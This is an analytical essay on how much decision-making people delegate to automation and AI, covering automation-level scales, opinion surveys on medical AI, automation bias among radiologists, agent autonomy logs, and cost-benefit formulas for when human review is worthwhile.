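Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. For a hospital patient with diabetes, a sensor measures blood sugar, software predicts how it will change over the next hour, a nurse or the software chooses a dose of insulin, and a nurse or a pump delivers it.

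A hospital can automate each function to a different degree. It might leave the measuring entirely to the sensor but have a nurse choose every dose. Parasuraman and colleagues describe these degrees with a ten-level scale, which looks like this for the insulin dose:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the nurse works out the dose and gives it |
| 2 | Lists all the possible doses |
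| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one dose |
| 5 | Gives that dose if the nurse approves |
| 6 | Gives the dose unless the nurse vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Gives the dose, then informs the nurse |
| 8 | Gives the dose and informs the nurse only if she asks |
| 9 | Gives the dose and informs the nurse only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Chooses and gives every dose, ignoring the nurse |

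At levels 5 and 6, the nurse can stop a dose before the patient gets it. If she is busy with someone else, the patient gets no insulin at level 5 and whatever dose the software chose at level 6. A short delay usually does little harm, whereas a large overdose can kill, so level 5, which requires her approval, is safer here. Requiring approval is less safe for an implanted defibrillator, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping can't wait for a cardiologist to approve the shock.

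Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider how each level of automation would affect the people who work with the machine. They warned that operators of highly automated systems can become complacent, lose track of what is going on and lose their skills.

### What predicts how much people hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, were interested in which level people prefer. They collected about 1,000 responses from American online workers, each about one of 100 tasks, which ranged from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner. Half of the responses were about doing the task oneself and half about asking someone else to do it. People chose between four arrangements:

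1. a human does the task without AI
2. a human leads and the AI assists
3. the AI leads and a human assists, for example by confirming its choices
4. the AI does the task alone

The second arrangement was the most popular, and few people chose the fourth. None of the 100 tasks had an average answer of 3.5 or higher, the researchers' threshold for a preference for full automation.

People also rated their task on four factors that the researchers expected to matter.

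| Factor | What it covered | Relation to handing over more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the AI is able, acts in the person's interests and needs to explain itself | The strongest, for ability and interests; weak for explanations |
| Difficulty | Effort, expertise, social skills, creativity and confidence in human ability | People handed over less if the task needed social skills (correlation about −0.3) or creativity (−0.2 to −0.3) |
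| Risk | Need for accountability, chance of failure and harm from failure | Not statistically significant |
| Motivation | Enjoyment, wish to learn and value of the task | Not statistically significant |

The results for risk and motivation account for the number of relationships tested. The result for risk is surprising because higher stakes made people choose humans more often in the experiments. But those effects were modest even when little besides the stakes changed, and a modest effect could easily disappear among 100 tasks that differ in many ways. Only four or five people rated each task in each half of the survey, and they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.06 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to someone else.

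The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because saying that one trusts an AI to complete a task reliably is close to saying that one would let it do the task. The survey is also more than seven years old, and few of its respondents would have used an AI that could do many of the listed tasks.

Baumann and colleagues used a similar four-step scale in the Swiss survey that found growing support for leaving decisions to humans alone. The two scales differ at the third step. In the Swiss scale, the AI decides and a human can intervene, which is close to the veto at level 6. In Lubars and Tan's scale, the AI asks for suggestions or confirmation, which is closer to the approval at level 5.

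The two papers also use "human in the loop" to mean different things. For Baumann and colleagues, it means the human keeps the main authority to decide, and they use "human on the loop" when a human supervises and can step in. For Lubars and Tan, "human in the loop" means the AI leads. A hospital that promises to keep a human in the loop could therefore mean that a doctor makes the decision or that a doctor confirms what the software decided. A patient might be happy with only one of these arrangements.

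### Doing the work and holding authority

On a single scale from "human only" to "AI only", giving the machine more work also means giving it more control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, tested this assumption for AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of work and everyday life, and each person judged one task from each area.

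For each task, people said how much of it they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). These are the answers for three of the areas:

| Area | Average | Want AI to do none of it | Want AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Personal finance had the third-highest share of people who would hand over everything and the second-highest share who would hand over nothing, so its middling average combines two opposed groups.

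People answered separate questions about how much collaboration with the AI a task would need, and how far the AI should take the lead if they worked as a team. Those who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the task. But people who thought a task needed more collaboration didn't want the AI to do any less of it, once the researchers allowed for their other answers. For example, someone might want an agent to search hundreds of flights and draw up an itinerary, but still want to talk it over and pick the flight.

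Many people described arrangements like this in their own words. One wanted an AI to work "autonomously" but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Some people want to keep the final say even for booking, where a mistake does little harm. In nearly half of the answers (48%), people asked the AI to carry out the task or take action itself. In two thirds (66%), they asked it to help or work alongside them, and in about a quarter they asked for both.

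Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human stays involved or decides. They have good evidence that people want a human to stay involved, but weaker evidence that people insist on the final say. People explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human in only 8.8% of the answers. Perhaps they assumed that an agent working for them would do as they said. Or perhaps many people don't think about review until a pollster offers it as an option, as Pew did, in which case polls may overstate how much they care about it.

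These respondents were also unusually friendly to AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and only those willing to give it at least part of a task described how it should work. People who refused might have had more to say about oversight.

As in Lubars and Tan's survey, trust was the best predictor of how much people would hand over. One more point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with an increase of almost half a point in how much work they would give the AI. With trust held constant, how much a task affected other people's well-being made no significant difference. But if higher stakes make people trust an AI less, that effect would appear in these results as an effect of trust.

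### What patients want and what clinicians think they want

In healthcare, oversight usually means that a clinician checks the machine's work for the patient. Vaidya reports that over half of US adults in the November 2026 Gallup poll were comfortable with AI's clinical decisions if a clinician checked them. That share is well above Pew's 30%, perhaps because Pew didn't mention review in its question, but the questions also differed in other ways.

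Clinicians seem to underestimate how open patients are. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), which appears to summarise the same poll, reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Patients' actual openness was 20 percentage points higher, which would put it at about 56%. The 36% describes what clinicians believe about their patients, although a news report on the survey, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026), presents the gap as a difference in comfort between patients and doctors. A doctor could be comfortable with AI and still expect patients to object to it.

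If clinicians were asked to imagine AI working alone while patients imagined it working under supervision, the gap between their answers might be weak evidence that anyone was mistaken. A real mistake would matter, though, because a clinic that thinks its patients will refuse AI may not offer it, or may use it without telling them.

According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), a clinician's presence made people in a University of Michigan study 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit in the scenarios they were given, though the AI's accuracy mattered more than anything else. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* adds that many respondents were comfortable with AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker on its own. People may want the clinician there to explain the results, to keep them company or to catch mistakes,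 and only the last of these depends on how well the clinician checks the machine.

### How little control is enough

One experiment suggests that people want some control but don't need much of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied what participants could do with the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

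| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Move each one up or down by at most 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. In a later study, people were as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts only very slightly as when they could adjust them a lot. In another, being able to adjust the forecasts made people more satisfied with the process and kept them from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

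Earlier research had found that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. Even so, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts did better than those who could only accept or reject them, because more of them used the model. Their small changes made the forecasts slightly less accurate, but the results were still much better than their own guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that limiting the size of the changes produced better results over time than allowing any change.

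This could help persuade people to use accurate models, but it also makes their comfort a poor guide to how much control they have. If a token adjustment reassures them as much as a real one, a company could offer a control that does almost nothing and get the same approval. However, the participants made the changes themselves, and only $5 was at stake. A patient whose doctor reviews an AI's decision relies on someone else's control and may care more about whether it is real. Participants in the life-support experiments, for instance, doubted that a junior doctor would overrule an AI.

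### Human and machine together in breast screening

Whether review deserves people's confidence depends on what reviewers do. The best evidence for combining humans with AI comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial compared the standard arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with one in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk. With the AI, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. These radiologists could see the AI's scores and the spots it had marked as suspicious.

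Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Both percentages are shares of all cancers found at screening or diagnosed before the next one. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. In interim results, the AI had also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

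On Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, the AI took over much of the analysis, while radiologists still chose which women to call back for more tests. The AI also decided how much human attention each mammogram got. This may work better than asking a person to approve every output of a machine, because the second radiologist's time goes to the women most likely to have cancer.

The trial shows that people and AI together can outperform people alone, but no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists' checking added. The radiologists may have caught many of the AI's mistakes, or they may have improved mainly by following it. A patient who wants a doctor to protect her from the machine's errors would need to know which of these happened.

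### Reviewers who defer and reviewers who overrule

Radiologists often follow an AI when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

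| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The study was small, with only a handful of very experienced radiologists, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But radiologists reading invented recommendations in a study had more reason to be on guard than a tired radiologist at the end of a shift.

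Reviewers can also trust the machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better for either the AI or a radiologist to handle a case alone than for one to assist the other.

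These results can both be true. A radiologist who can't tell when the AI is wrong will follow it in some cases where she shouldn't and overrule it in others where she shouldn't. Her review helps only if she catches more mistakes than she introduces:

mistakes after review = machine's mistakes − mistakes caught + right answers wrongly overruled

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 4% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases:

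| Machine | Mistakes before review | Caught | Right answers wrongly overruled | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 95% correct | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weaker machine's results and makes the better machine's results slightly worse. A better machine makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and gives more right answers for her to wrongly overrule.

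Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the human was better alone, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems that are now several years old. Today's machines are better at many of these tasks, so more cases probably resemble the bottom row of the table.

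But counting every mistake equally can make review look worse than it is. In the bottom row, review is still worthwhile if each mistake it catches would have done more than about 1.3 times as much harm as each wrongful overruling. The ratio could be far higher for an order to end life support, because only a wrongful approval is irreversible. This is a reason to keep a human veto over irreversible actions even when the machine is more accurate, as long as the human catches some of its mistakes.

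### Keeping reviewers able to check

Using AI every day may make reviewers worse at checking it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The AI was not assigned at random, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the drop.

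The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 88% of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI, and that those in their first ten years of practice were more concerned than others. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled in the mammography experiment. If new doctors train with AI, some may never learn to notice its mistakes. Training could help, but Yesil reports that only 20% of healthcare providers have had formal training in AI tools, although 89% used them in the past year.

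Having the machine explain itself does not reliably improve human review. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their joint decisions more accurate, particularly when the AI was wrong. A fluent explanation may reassure a reviewer without giving her anything to check. Wheeler and colleagues also cite evidence that people defer less when the system makes them stop and think. A program could, for example, hide its diagnosis until the doctor has entered her own. People find such systems less convenient, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may not want to slow its doctors down.

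### When review is a check

Human review works as a check when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, or can recognise the cases it gets wrong. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know that an alarming blood test followed a night of heavy drinking. If a program fails on scans of patients with metal implants, a radiologist who reads only those scans is a useful check on it. If she had to approve 1,000 scans with a few seconds for each, her review would add little.

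The reviewer must also be free to disagree. A junior doctor will probably agree with the software more often if she has to write a report only when she overrules it, or if she expects blame for overruling it wrongly but not for following it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but a doctor with the legal power to overrule a machine may still have strong practical reasons not to.

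An observer can't easily tell whether human review is real or a formality. A reviewer who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row may be working with an excellent machine or may not be looking. A hospital could find out by inserting invented patients with recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many its doctors stop. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. For decisions to end life support, this kind of test may be one of the few available, since nobody can check a real approval after the patient has died.

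## What people do when the choice is theirs

Hospitals decide how closely their doctors check an AI, but at home people can ask a chatbot about a lump or a blood test and act on the answer without anyone checking it. Many do, although Americans seem to have become less open to AI in their medical care.

A poll commissioned by Ohio State University's medical centre appears to show that people have become less open to AI in their care, even though many use it for health decisions. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,007 US adults in January 2026 and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% of 1,006 people in the 2024 round (Healio, *Despite being 'scary,' 70% of US patients comfortable with AI use*, 2024). A ten-point fall between samples of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet 51% of adults in the 2026 poll had used AI to make an important health decision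 without consulting a medical professional (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2026).

### How many people rely on AI for health decisions

The 51% who relied on AI for an important health decision are probably a share of AI users, not of all adults. The medical centre and CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* both describe the figure as a share of all adults surveyed. But CIDRAP limits the poll's list of uses, such as the 62% who used AI to understand symptoms, to people who use AI, and the 51% may have the same base. Other surveys make it implausible that half of all adults have relied on AI for such a decision, because only about a third use it for health at all. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight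 health reasons, and KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives 32% for the past year.

About one adult in six has made such a decision if the 51% refers to people who use AI for health (51% of 34%), or about one in four if it refers to everyone who uses a chatbot for anything.

If 51% of all adults had relied on AI alone, at least 9% of adults must have done so without being open to AI in their care, because only 42% are open to it. But if the true share is nearer 17%, everyone who relied on AI alone could be among that 42%, and the poll would not show that anyone acted against their stated view.

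About half of US adults use chatbots, so each percentage of chatbot users in Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) roughly halves when restated as a percentage of all adults.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Getting health information quickly | 55% | 28% |
| Working out what is causing symptoms | 50% | 25% |
| Getting health information at little or no cost | 43% | 22% |
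| Understanding lab results | 39% | 20% |
| Asking about something uncomfortable to discuss | 35% | 18% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 29% | 15% |

Some people use AI despite their doubts. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical details such as test results, and 65% of these people were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited than concerned. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited, so this group makes up roughly a third of health chatbot users.

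These surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as an "important" decision, and they may forget a question they asked an AI months ago or not realise that AI wrote the summary above their search results. The surveys also can't show whether the AI changed what anyone did.

### Advice leaves the decision with the user

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer. Perhaps people accept advice from AI because they still make the final decision, and object only when AI would decide for them. This would fit the polls in which people were far more open to medical AI with human review than without it.

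Most people who use AI for health seem to treat it as an adviser. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a late-2025 West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it for their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% used it afterwards. Of those who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. One woman told PBS that she usually consults ChatGPT before booking an appointment, because "It'll let me know if something's serious or not".

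People also don't need to trust AI much to use it for health information. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the information's accuracy, and 34% distrusted it. It makes sense to consult a source one distrusts if one can easily check its answer and ignore it without penalty.

But some people act on the answer without checking it. In the same survey, 14% of recent users said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to about 14 million adults, which looks too high. About a quarter of adults have ever asked AI about health, and 14% of that group would be only about 9 million. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who asked about their mental health didn't follow up with a professional. Many of these questions may not have needed a doctor. Still, someone who stays at home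 because a chatbot said their chest pain was harmless has made the final decision only in a formal sense, since they heard no other opinion.

### Letting AI agents act without approval

AI agents are a harder test of this explanation because they can act as well as advise, for example by changing files, sending messages or placing trades. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

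Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows each instruction. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is a move from level 5, where nothing happens without approval, towards level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the user. Supervising this way suits work that people can undo, since the agent may do damage before anyone interrupts it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

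People seem to care more about what an agent sets out to do than about each step it takes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Users may have approved so many actions because most commands are harmless, rather than because they had stopped looking.

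Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts may delegate more because they can say exactly what they want and recognise mistakes.

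Users also consider the stakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners' permission decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, and that they cared whether they could undo it. But how closely they monitored the agent also depended on how much time they had and how tired they were. When people are busy, they therefore sometimes let an agent do things they would not accept on reflection.

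Most of what agents do carries little risk. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents, almost half of them in software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. Only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving each of many steps becomes impractical.

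Irreversible actions can be rare and still occur in many tasks. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a chain of 100 actions would include at least one 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

Claude classified these actions and tended to label them as involving a human when none was involved, so 73% is an upper limit. But Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the work later, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

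Logs record what users do but not why. A programmer who switches off approval may trust the agent, be in a hurry, or be working on a copy that nobody minds losing. Nobody asked these users beforehand what they would let an agent do, so the logs can't show whether anyone went beyond their own limits. Default settings also affect the figures. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on most plans, so a user who now lets the agent run may never have changed the setting.

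The logs therefore only partly support the final-say explanation. Many users hand over the final say on individual steps, but they keep more control over the goal and can usually stop the agent or undo its work.

### Choosing for oneself

Chatbot users choose the tool, the question and when to ask it, but patients whose doctor uses AI often choose none of these. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) found that 53% of adults feel they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% would like more say. 72% consider it extremely or very important that providers tell them if they use AI in their care.

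People may therefore object less to AI itself than to someone else imposing it on them. This would help explain why so many people use health chatbots even though 60% are uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI. It would also fit the strong opposition to AI in insurance claims, hiring and parole.

However, people are sometimes warier when a machine would affect them personally. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving cars, autonomous surgery and two military uses. On a four-point scale, support for self-driving cars averaged 2.41 in 2020, but willingness to ride in one averaged 2.19. People were also less willing to undergo autonomous surgery than to support it as a policy.

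Both patterns could arise because people care less about choosing to use a machine than about being able to overrule it afterwards. A chatbot user can ignore bad advice, but a patient under anaesthetic can't stop the machine. Researchers could test this by letting some patients choose whether their doctor uses AI, while the doctor makes the final decision for everyone. If the patients given a choice were no more comfortable than the others, a lack of choice would not be what bothers people about a doctor's AI.

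### When the alternative is no doctor

A person can prefer a doctor to a chatbot and still prefer a chatbot to no help. Pollsters usually ask about AI in a setting where a doctor is present, but at two in the morning, or for someone without insurance, the choice may be between a chatbot and waiting. People who use a chatbot in those situations aren't contradicting what they told the pollster.

In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. The share was 32% among people in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% among those in households earning $180,000 or more. Sixteen percent of recent users couldn't get access to a provider, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by one in the past. These groups may overlap.

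Lack of access may also lead some younger adults to use AI for health despite being uncomfortable with it. Younger adults were the age group least comfortable with AI in their own care. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said that not having a regular doctor or not being able to get an appointment was a major reason for turning to AI, compared with 18% of users of all ages.

But most people who use AI for health don't give these reasons. In KFF's poll, 65% of users cited getting quick information or support as a major reason, and 19% cited the cost of seeing a professional. Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults, who can most easily afford a doctor, are more likely than others to use chatbots for health. Still, the wish for a quick answer is partly a problem of access too, because patients may have to wait weeks to see a doctor.

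### Does familiarity lower concern?

People may also worry less about machines once they have used them. Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more supportive of self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but that scores on a short test of knowledge about AI made no difference. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task.

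Horowitz and colleagues also proposed that people find it easier to hand a task to a machine if they already leave it to another person. Among people who had never used a ride-sharing app, 42% supported self-driving cars. Among those who had used one before the pandemic, 62% to 67% did, depending on how often they used it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and other factors. But people who use new apps may just like new technology. People without a driving licence also leave the driving to others, yet they were only slightly more supportive than licence holders, and that difference could be due to chance.

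To test the idea further, the researchers compared support for autonomous surgery and self-driving cars. They predicted more support for autonomous surgery because patients already leave operations to surgeons, but they found no significant difference, even after excluding people who had used ride-sharing apps.

Wider use has not made Americans more open to AI in their care, either. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot. By June 2026, 51% said they use one. Over roughly the same period, openness in the Ohio State poll fell by ten points. The evidence on age is mixed. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that this use grew most among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users, and Pew found older adults becoming more hopeful about medical AI. But adults under 50 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for health,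 and those under 30 have become more pessimistic.

It is also hard to tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it, or whether people who are already comfortable use it more. The logs from Claude Code have the same problem, because programmers who dislike giving an agent freedom may quit long before their 750th session. That would raise the rate of automatic approval among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits. A study that followed the same people from their first session, and asked them at intervals what they would let the agent do, would separate the two effects.

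Horowitz and colleagues suggest that their surgery prediction failed because a passenger can judge the situation and change their mind, whereas a surgical patient is sometimes unconscious and can't manage the risk. Surgery is also rare, so patients have little chance to get used to it. Both points apply when a machine could switch off the ventilator of a patient in a coma, so people's growing ease with agents they can interrupt is weak evidence that they would accept such a decision.

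## Turning the public's line into delegation boundaries

A hospital that buys a program for its intensive care unit has to decide what the program may do alone. A benefits agency and a company that sells AI agents face the same kind of decision. None of them can copy the answer directly from a poll, because they have to set delegation boundaries for particular cases and polls cover broad tasks such as diagnosis. Most respondents also don't know how often the machine is wrong.

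### Setting a boundary step by step

The evidence on stakes, predictability and moral objections suggests this procedure:

1. Rate how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Test how often the machine errs, and whether staff can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong.
3. Ask whether the decision depends on values, or on what the affected person wants, as well as on facts.
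4. Assign each kind of case to the machine alone, to the machine with human review, or to a human only.

Opposite mistakes about the same decision need separate ratings in step 1, because doctors can correct a wrong decision to keep a ventilator on but not a wrong decision to switch it off.

Step 2 requires cases with known answers. A hospital can test a scan-reading program on old scans of patients whose later diagnosis is on record. The same test doesn't work for decisions to withdraw a ventilator, because no one knows whether the patients who died afterward would have recovered. Patients who stayed on the ventilator are a biased sample, since doctors mostly kept treating those they had hopes for. A hospital that can't measure how often a program makes fatal mistakes has no good basis for letting it decide alone.

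Step 3 often splits a decision into parts. A program may estimate a patient's chance of waking up, but whether that chance justifies months of treatment depends on what the patient would have wanted. When a value judgement covers many people, such as patients competing for donor livers, humans can set the weights openly and let a formula apply them.

The table applies the procedure to some familiar cases. The assignments are illustrations, and a hospital with different test results might reach others.

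| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Can staff foresee failures? | Values or wishes involved? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a routine check-up | Small and reversible | Hardly matters | No | Machine alone |
| Shocking a heart in a lethal rhythm | Death | Partly, from testing | The patient agreed in advance | Machine alone, with settings chosen by a doctor |
| Reading scans with a program that fails on metal implants | Possibly death | Yes | No | Human review, at least of the implant scans |
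| Refusing an insurance claim | Serious, often reversible | Often not | Partly | Human review of every refusal |
| Switching off a ventilator | Death | No | Yes | Human only, perhaps with a machine's prognosis |

A defibrillator leaves no time for human review, so the doctor and patient have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the device and its settings.

### When review is worth its cost

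Reviewers are expensive, so a hospital needs to know which cases deserve their attention. If reviewers never overrule a right answer, review pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases, a review costs 3, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Dividing both sides by 60% gives a simpler test, which is that review pays when:

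error rate × cost of an error > 5

If an error causes a loss of 100, the score is 2, so reviewing every case isn't worthwhile. But suppose 90% of the errors occur in 10% of the cases, and staff can recognise those cases, such as the implant scans. The error rate is then 18% in that group and about 0.22% in the rest.

| Cases | Error rate | Score if an error costs 100 | Score if an error costs 10,000 |
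|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 2% | 2 | 200 |
| The recognisable tenth | 18% | 18 | 1,800 |
| The other nine tenths | 0.22% | 0.22 | 22 |

When an error costs 100, staff should review the recognisable tenth and leave the rest to the machine. When it costs 10,000, even the safer cases score well above 5, and staff should review everything. The total costs for 1,000 cases, including both the reviews and the errors that remain, confirm this:

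| Policy | Total if an error costs 100 | Total if an error costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Review the recognisable tenth | 1,220 | 92,300 |
| Review everything | 3,800 | 83,000 |

With these numbers, staff should review nothing if an error costs less than about 28 and everything if it costs more than 2,250. In between, they should review only the tenth of cases they can recognise as risky. If they could not recognise risky cases, they should review everything when an error costs more than 250 and nothing when it costs less. Stakes alone therefore determine the best policy when they are very low or very high, but over a wide middle range it also depends on how foreseeable the machine's failures are.

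The result also depends on the reviewers. If tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises from 5 to 15. Reviewers also overrule some right answers, which the formula leaves out. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors but overrule 4% of right answers. In 10,000 of the safer cases, which contain about 22 errors, they would catch 13 errors and wrongly overrule about 400 right answers. Reviewing these cases makes sense only if an uncaught error does at least 30 times as much harm as a needless overruling, and a little more to justify the reviewers' time. In 1,000 of the recognisable cases, the same reviewers would catch 108 errors and wrongly overrule 33 right answers, so they would help even if both mistakes did equal harm.

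A ratio of 30 to 1 is plausible for an order to switch off a ventilator, since needlessly overruling it usually means a few extra days of treatment. It's less plausible for a cancer diagnosis, where a reviewer who wrongly overrules the machine may leave a tumour untreated. So high stakes alone don't justify reviewing every decision.

### Boundaries for AI agents

Users can't practically approve every action an AI agent takes, so a developer can use the review formula to select the actions that need approval. The formula can include both severity and reversibility, which Tomašev and colleagues treat separately. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of its actions, and the harm from a mistake is 1 if the user can undo it and 1,000 if not. Multiplying the error rate by the harm gives 0.02 for reversible actions and 20 for irreversible ones, so with the same threshold of 5, the user should approve only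 the irreversible ones. In Anthropic's logs, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight approvals per 1,000 actions.

This works only if the software can recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Deleting a backup looks harmless until the original file is lost. Small payments may each be easy to reverse but together empty an account before anyone notices. A developer could deal with such cases by checking single actions and also limiting what an agent may do in total, for instance with a daily spending cap.

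Developers also set the boundary for the many users who keep a product's default permission setting without thinking about it. Developers should therefore choose that default as carefully as a hospital sets its policy.

### What the formula leaves out

If a machine never made a mistake, every score in the formula would be zero and review would never be worthwhile. Objections like Weizenbaum's would remain, because they have nothing to do with error.

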